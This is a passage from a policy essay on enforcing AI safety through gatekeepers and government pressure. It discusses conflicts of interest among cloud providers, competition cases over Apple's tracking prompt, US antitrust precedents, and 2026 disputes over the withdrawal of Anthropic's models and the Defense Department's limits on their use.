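By this reasoning, industry self-regulation is the weakest of the four arrangements. The mechanisms depend on the AI company's honesty, but the same company would decide whether to use them and could stop when they became expensive. A national regulator could demand the company's records, and countries that signed an agreement could set up a shared body to certify the evidence. A cloud provider has no such legal powers, but it can at least stop supplying the company with computing power.

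The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. On the other two, the second rater was one step more pessimistic.

### Providers that profit from the developer

Some of the largest AI developers have no outside provider to police them. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, so the same executives would decide whether to break a rule and whether to enforce it. Heim and colleagues argue that any legal duty should also cover internal use, since a company could otherwise escape it by never recording itself as a customer.

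Other providers invest in the developers they supply. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and OpenAI had just agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. If Microsoft had cut OpenAI off for breaking a safety rule, it would have lost some of that revenue and reduced the value of its stake. Disabling a few of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions cost Microsoft very little by comparison.

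A provider may also be tempted to be too strict, because some of its customers are its rivals. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Usage records could reveal when a competitor was preparing a new model and roughly how large it would be. Any scheme under which providers monitor training runs would need to keep those records away from their own AI teams. Similarly, members of the Frontier Model Forum may use one another's warnings only for safety and security.

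Independent providers avoid some of these conflicts but may depend heavily on one customer. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and does not develop leading models of its own, got 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. A provider in that position could hardly afford to suspend its largest customer, even with clear proof of a breach.

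## Gatekeepers' own interests and competition law

A gatekeeper that depends on one customer may be too lenient, while one that competes with its customers may be too strict, because a rule that protects users can also weaken rivals. Proving one of these effects doesn't disprove the other. To tell them apart, one can ask whether the gatekeeper obeys its own rule, whether a less restrictive rule would protect users equally well, and who gains. European competition authorities have examined all three questions in cases about a privacy rule on iPhones.

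### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before combining a user's activity with data from other companies for advertising. Apps must ask through a pop-up that Apple designed, called App Tracking Transparency. If the user refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple also forbids developers from identifying the phone in other ways, but the phone can't enforce this ban automatically.

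Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared versions of about 1,700 apps from before and after the change. Of the older versions, 26 per cent sent the identifier over the internet, while none of the newer ones did on a phone set to refuse tracking. But the newer versions still contained an average of 3.6 tracking tools, down from 3.7. Nine apps used a service from an Alibaba subsidiary that worked out a shared identifier on its own servers, which Apple's rules prohibit. The researchers ran each app for only 30 seconds, so they may have missed others. They told Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February, some apps were still fetching an identifier, and others had encrypted the exchange so outsiders could not read it.

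Apple's tracking rule hurt businesses that relied on targeted advertising. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that click-through rates fell by 37 per cent on the Meta advertisements most affected. Online retailers that had relied heavily on Meta lost 8 to 40 per cent of their revenue relative to less reliant ones, depending on the estimation method. Small retailers bore most of the loss. Any effective limit on tracking would have cost these businesses some revenue, so the losses don't show that Apple designed the rule to hurt anyone.

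App developers coped better. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) used apps on Google's store as a comparison and found that the number of apps on Apple's store dipped and then recovered, with no meaningful change in users' engagement or ratings.

### What the competition authorities objected to

France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It accepted that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim but objected to how Apple's tracking prompt worked. The prompt didn't meet the requirements for consent under French privacy law, so app publishers had to show a second one. Users therefore had to agree twice to be tracked, but could refuse in one step. Apple asked only once for consent to its own advertising, and at first didn't ask at all.

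The best evidence against Apple came from the French privacy regulator, CNIL, which had no reason to favour advertisers. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, CNIL advised that small changes to the pop-up would remove the duplication and keep the protection. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) similarly found that a single request could have protected users equally well, and fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025. Apple said it would appeal (Ferrari and Hirst, 2025, *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules*), and it has also appealed against the French fine.

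Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, looked more closely at the wording of Apple's pop-ups. Its preliminary view was that the pop-up for other companies steered people towards refusing, with a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", while the one for Apple's own "personalised advertising" steered them towards accepting. Apple disagreed but offered to change both. Its commitments became binding in August 2026 and run for seven years under an independent trustee. PPC Land (2026) reports that the case ended without a fine or a formal finding that Apple had broken the law. *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026), a press release from the advertising industry body ZAW, nevertheless describes the rules as "found to be in breach of antitrust law".

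Apple defines tracking as linking data from different companies. Its advertising uses data from its own services, so it could argue that it obeys its own rule. But Apple wrote that definition, and it suits a company with plenty of data of its own. Kollnig and colleagues found that iPhones sent serial numbers and account identifiers to Apple's store, and that other developers could not get this data.

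The evidence on who gained is less clear. Aridor and colleagues found that retailers moved advertising money from Meta to Google, and Apple's own share of the market rose sharply, according to early press reports. Apple also takes a commission when people pay for an app but usually gets nothing from an app's advertising, so it would profit if developers started charging, but few did. PPC Land cites an estimate by the economist Reinhold Kesler that the rule raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points.

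When competition authorities make a private rule fairer to companies, they can also make it more annoying for the people it protects. Under this remedy, from iOS 27.2, apps across the EU can again ask people for permission to track them a year after they refused, according to *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026). Someone who refused 40 apps could get 40 repeat requests a year unless they turn off all requests in the phone's settings.

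### Three US Supreme Court cases

When competitors write or apply a rule together, American antitrust law can make their association liable too. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. Hydrolevel, a small company, sold a version with a time delay and won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on the relevant part of its boiler code. He and the chairman planned a letter asking the society whether a time delay was acceptable. Staff forwarded the letter to the chairman, who drafted the official answer.

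That answer implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller used it to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The two men had acted with its apparent authority, and the Court reasoned that liability would encourage the society to supervise its volunteers.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. A manufacturer had asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, and an expert panel had agreed. Steel tubing companies then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its 1980 annual meeting, where group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits explained their opposition at the meeting, and members rejected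 plastic tubing by 394 votes to 390.

The steel companies had raised a real safety concern, that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes, and had followed the association's rules. Allied argued that influencing the code was a form of lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The Court disagreed, because the association was a private body and the companies had a financial interest in the result.

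*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a state agency on which practising dentists held six of the eight seats. When beauticians and shopping-mall kiosks began to whiten teeth more cheaply, dentists complained, mostly about the prices. The board sent at least 47 letters telling people to stop. It also used the malls as a chokepoint by warning their operators that the kiosks were breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, took action against the board. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

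These cases suggest several safeguards for a body that sets AI safety rules:

- Members should not interpret a rule in a dispute about a competitor's product, and someone without a stake should check official answers before they go out.
- No company or industry should be able to win a vote by recruiting members, and the body should publish its technical reasons.
- If the body claims the protection of public authority, an official outside the industry should review the substance of its decisions and be able to overturn them.

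The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will need all of these if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run it. Unlike FINRA, it would have no federal supervisor, so a rival denied approval could sue the authority and the three companies.

### The advertisers' alliance that closed

An association can also collapse before a court decides whether it did anything wrong. The World Federation of Advertisers launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to develop common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful content. X sued the federation and several advertisers in August 2024, alleging that they had used GARM to organise a boycott that cost the company billions of dollars. The federation closed GARM within days.

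On 26 March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit. "X has not stated an antitrust injury," she wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. Antitrust law protects competition, so a company that sues has to show more than its own lost sales. X appealed. The law professor Yun (2026) argued in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* that when members of an association bargain jointly, the harm falls directly on the company they bargain with, even if it isn't their competitor.

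X and the federation settled on 29 July 2026. The federation promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar (Sriram, 2026, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*). It is unclear whether X is still pursuing its appeal against the advertisers.

Government enforcers don't have to prove the kind of injury that X failed to show. In April 2026 the FTC accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of illegally agreeing on common "brand safety" standards through trade associations. All three settled, as did Omnicom and IPG, and a sixth agency, Havas, later agreed to a similar order. Because the agencies settled, no court has decided whether the standards were illegal. AI developers still have reason to worry, because the FTC brought an enforcement action over joint standards that led companies to withhold business from others.

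### Could AI developers agree to wait?

A developer may decide on its own to delay a model or turn away a customer, but agreeing with competitors to do so creates legal risk. If the three largest developers agreed not to release a model until all of them had solved some safety problem, customers would wait longer for a better product, and smaller rivals might accuse the three of protecting their existing sales.

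The developers would probably answer that competition was making them careless. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against one another on price, on the grounds that low bids might lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful, because only Congress could make that exception to antitrust law.

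A narrower agreement, in which developers use a common test, publish the results and decide separately how to respond, would have a better chance in court because courts are usually more tolerant of cooperation that gives buyers useful information. A short joint delay to repair a flaw that affects all the models might also be defensible, particularly if outside experts set its length. But nobody can be sure until a court considers such a case, and companies that lose a private antitrust suit pay three times the damage they caused.

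Refusing a customer raises the same problem. An agreement among firms to blacklist a customer could be an illegal boycott, even if they suspected the customer of developing a weapon. Sharing the facts behind the suspicion is safer. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to protect themselves from fraud by exchanging information about builders who ordered more cement than their jobs required. AI developers could likewise warn one another about a customer seeking help with a pathogen, and each could decide for itself whether to close the account.

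Encouragement from the White House would not make a broader agreement legal. Oil companies raised that defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), after buying up surplus petrol to support its price. The Court held that officials' approval gave the companies no immunity without authorisation from Congress. The same reasoning would apply to any agreement AI companies made under the White House Accord, which Congress did not authorise.

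In 2015, Congress protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged information about cyberattacks, but there is no known equivalent for AI safety. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, but a favourable answer doesn't stop a competitor from suing. The department and the FTC made planning harder in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

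European law allows restrictive agreements if they improve products, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no competition concern if anyone can take part, the process is transparent, access is fair and nobody has to comply. The last condition is a problem for safety because the standards that are easiest to defend under competition law are ones that careless developers can ignore.

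An exemption for AI should therefore be narrow. It could cover warnings about specific dangers, and temporary delays that a public official approves with a published reason and an end date. It should exclude agreements on prices, wages and the division of customers, since companies don't need to coordinate on these to make a model safer.

### Opening the app stores

Competition law can also weaken a gatekeeper by giving its customers alternatives. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let iPhone users install apps from rival stores. Developers can now reach at least some customers through those stores, whether Apple treated them unfairly or removed them for good reason.

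In the earlier invented example, breaking the store's rule was profitable for the developer once it could keep more than half of its business elsewhere. A developer that could keep 40 per cent through a website would comply, but if a rival store let it keep another 20 per cent, it would break the rule.

Apple still checks apps in rival European stores for malware and fraud, but it can't apply all its content rules to them. In February 2025 one of these stores, AltStore, began offering a pornography app called Hot Tub. Apple complained that European law had forced it to allow an app it would never have accepted in its own store. But adult pornography is legal, so the case also shows the benefit of the law, which is that Apple no longer decides alone what adults may install. Public law still covers illegal content, since the EU's ban on nudify tools applies whichever store carries the app.

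Apple has long defended its control as a safety measure. In Epic Games' lawsuit against the company, a trial judge accepted in 2021 that security was a legitimate reason to restrict other stores, and an appeals court upheld the main ruling in 2023. The US Justice Department was more skeptical when it sued Apple in 2024, calling the company's privacy and security arguments "an elastic shield" that stretched or shrank to suit Apple's business.

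In the letter about Grok that Senator Wyden's office published, the three senators warned Apple and Google that inaction would undermine this safety defence. If Apple asks courts to protect its control because that control keeps users safe, its failures to find nudify apps are evidence against that claim. But those failures don't prove that rival stores would do better, and nobody has published a comparison of how many such apps each kind of store carries.

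Phone makers could reduce leakage by applying a few safety checks to every app, whichever store it comes from. In August 2025, Google announced a plan for most Android phones to block apps from developers who had not verified their identity, which would make it harder for a banned developer to return under another name. But F-Droid, an independent store for free software, objected that the plan would give Google power over developers who had deliberately avoided its store.

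## Government pressure on private gatekeepers

When France and Italy fined Apple over its tracking prompt, their competition authorities issued formal decisions that Apple could appeal. Officials often put pressure on gatekeepers with less ceremony. They have four main ways of doing it:

- **Duty.** A law requires the gatekeeper to enforce something.
- **Threat.** An official warns of trouble unless the gatekeeper acts, without using a legal procedure.
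- **Override.** The government replaces the gatekeeper's decision about whom to serve with its own.
- **Punishment.** The government penalises a company for keeping a rule of its own.

Government pressure on a gatekeeper often hurts someone else, such as a developer whose app is removed. How fairly that person is treated depends on whether anyone gives them notice, explains the decision and allows an appeal.

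### Age checks in app stores

In May 2025 Texas enacted a law requiring app stores to check the age of everyone who opens an account. Stores would have to sort users into four age groups, tell developers each user's group, and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloaded an app. Utah had passed a similar law two months earlier, and Louisiana soon followed.

Apple and Google had about seven months to prepare for the Texas app store law. During that time, an industry group and some students sued to stop it. On 23 December, nine days before the law would have taken effect, a federal judge blocked it, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door. The US Supreme Court had upheld age checks on pornography sites six months earlier, but the Texas law also covered news and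 Bible apps. The judge's order was preliminary, and Texas appealed.

Supporters of these laws argue that one check in the app store is harder to dodge than separate checks in every app. But companies can also use such laws to shift the work to others. Meta and X, whose own apps would otherwise have to do more of the checking, publicly welcomed Utah's law. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and media at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that platforms "don't want to be the ones who are legally liable". The stores may also not check carefully. Michael Veale pointed to a court disclosure that reviewers for Samsung's store spent six minutes on each app and usually didn't open it.

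### Threats and the *Vullo* test

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, New York insurance regulator Maria Vullo offered to be lenient with the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed.

Under the Court's test, an official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it. But she violates the First Amendment if a reasonable person could take her conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the group's speech. Judges consider her wording and tone, her power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences.

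Even an official with little power over a gatekeeper can get it to act. In 2015 a sheriff in the Chicago area urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried sex ads, and both did so within days. An appeals court later ordered him to stop pressuring the companies. The digital-rights group EFF relies on that case, *Backpage v. Dart*, in its *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

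The Justice Department's pressure on Apple in 2025 is a harder case. On 2 October Apple removed ICEBlock, an app with more than a million users that let people report where they had seen immigration agents. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the department had demanded the removal that day. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about risks to officers. A gunman had fired on an immigration office in Dallas the week before, and officials said he had looked up such apps.

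Under the *Vullo* test, the evidence of coercion is substantial but incomplete. Bondi described a demand, and her department was suing Apple under antitrust law at the time. She had also warned ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, that he "better watch out". But she is not publicly known to have made a specific threat against Apple, and Apple may have feared another shooting. That fear doesn't explain why Apple also removed Eyes Up, which archived videos of arrests and did not report agents' current locations.

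Apple told Aaron that ICEBlock broke its rule on objectionable content. He could appeal to Apple but could not accuse it of violating the First Amendment, which binds only the government. In December he sued the officials instead. Bondi had announced the demand herself, which helps his case because most plaintiffs struggle to prove that officials caused a removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a suit over federal pressure on social networks largely because the plaintiffs could not show this. Proving a threat does not guarantee compensation either. An appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

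San Francisco's demands over nudify apps were also a threat, but a public one that cited specific laws and set a deadline.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Until June 2026, Anthropic decided for itself who could use its most dangerous models. In April, it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that Anthropic gave access only to selected infrastructure companies and that no regulator could have required it to withhold the model.

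In early June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

On 12 June the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and people defending computer networks in partner countries. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day, presumably because it could not tell which users were American. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining restrictions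 on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July.

The department used export controls, which normally cover items such as weapons and advanced chips. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, this rule fits chatbots poorly because their answers do not exist until someone asks a question. The department could have tried to list the models as controlled goods, but in 2025 it had abandoned the rule that would have covered model weights.

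Anthropic had little practical way to fight the order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the department imposed the approval system that Trump's order had disclaimed, with less process than the voluntary framework offered. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, although a company can still challenge one as unconstitutional. The department's reason for singling out Anthropic is unclear. A legal analysis in Just Security records speculation that the company's dispute with the Pentagon played a part, but nobody has produced proof.

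Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reasons that the government's framework was "voluntary" in name only once it had forced two models off the market. A developer that skips the review now risks losing its product after launch. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted.

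De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House decided to keep its framework secret. An ordinary licensing law would at least tell developers what they had to do. Conner points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, or whether a participating developer can still share a model with other governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

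### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over Anthropic's usage policy for Claude. The department had used Claude since 2024 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

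The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the limits on the military's use of Anthropic's model were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

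Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. Formal notice of the risk label arrived by email on 4 March. Two days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

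The department had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and penalized it without first giving it a hearing. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

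On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under the other law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

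The Washington ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

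The department can reasonably argue that it should set the limits, because voters can replace the officials who run the military but did not choose Anthropic's executives. Writing for a think tank allied with the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the department needs certainty from a supplier whose product is critical to its missions. The need for certainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do. It could also justify keeping Claude out of weapons systems, but not forbidding a contractor to use Claude in its payroll office.

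### Notice, reasons and appeal

| | Notice | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas age checks | Seven months | A public law | To a court, before the law took effect |
| ICEBlock | No known warning | Apple's rule on objectionable content | To Apple; a later suit against officials |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No known warning | A letter to Anthropic | Limited court review |
| Anthropic's usage limits | A three-day ultimatum | A memorandum, mostly after the fact | To two courts, after the penalties began |

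Texas gave the most protection, even though its law may restrict far more people than the other three actions did, because it had to publish and defend the rule before it harmed anyone. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips gave less warning, since it took effect before the public could comment.

### States that sue the developer

California and New York have started to act directly against AI developers. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (PYMNTS, *California Attorney General Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Safety Failures*, 2026).

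New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has created a unit to police model developers, chatbot operators and other businesses that use AI. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, the state's law on the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027.

A lawsuit gives the developer much of what Aaron lacked. OpenAI can read the accusations, challenge the evidence and appeal if it loses, and the public can follow the argument. But a lawsuit is slow and usually starts after the conduct it concerns. Just Security's essay on Mythos notes that neither RAISE nor California's SB 53 lets a regulator halt a model's release. The Commerce Department, however, got two models withdrawn in a day.

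### Backstop or leverage

Some of the best private enforcement has depended on a public backstop, meaning a law or regulator that can step in when private enforcement fails. For example, INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had little effect until the federal regulator shut the plant down. Just Security's essay proposes a similar power for AI, under which a regulator could test a model before release and pause the release if the model's capabilities exceeded limits set in advance. That would also spare cautious developers the antitrust risk of agreeing among themselves to wait.

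Critics worry that officials will use gatekeepers to escape the limits on their own power. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that Trump's June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The ICEBlock case shows why this approach appeals to officials. Bondi got the app removed within a day without a law, whereas Texas had to pass one and defend it in court.

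Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of power. A regulator strengthens private rules if it can act only on published grounds and a court can review its decisions. A developer then knows what will happen if it ignores an auditor or breaks its own safety framework. An open-ended power can weaken private rules, because the developer has to guess what officials want. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Suppliers that saw what happened next would have good reason not to raise them.

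Gatekeepers could make informal pressure easier to challenge by publishing the demands they receive, as GitHub did when Chinese authorities asked it to remove voice models. Congress could require officials to put such demands in writing and name the law they rely on. With these steps in place, Aaron would have known from the start whom to sue and over what, though a determined official could still apply pressure informally.

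Texas's seven months' notice would be far too long in an emergency, such as the release of a model that could hack hospitals and power stations. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately for 14 days, but require them to publish their reasons and persuade a judge before extending the ban. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its order against Anthropic by 26 June, the day it began to relax the order.
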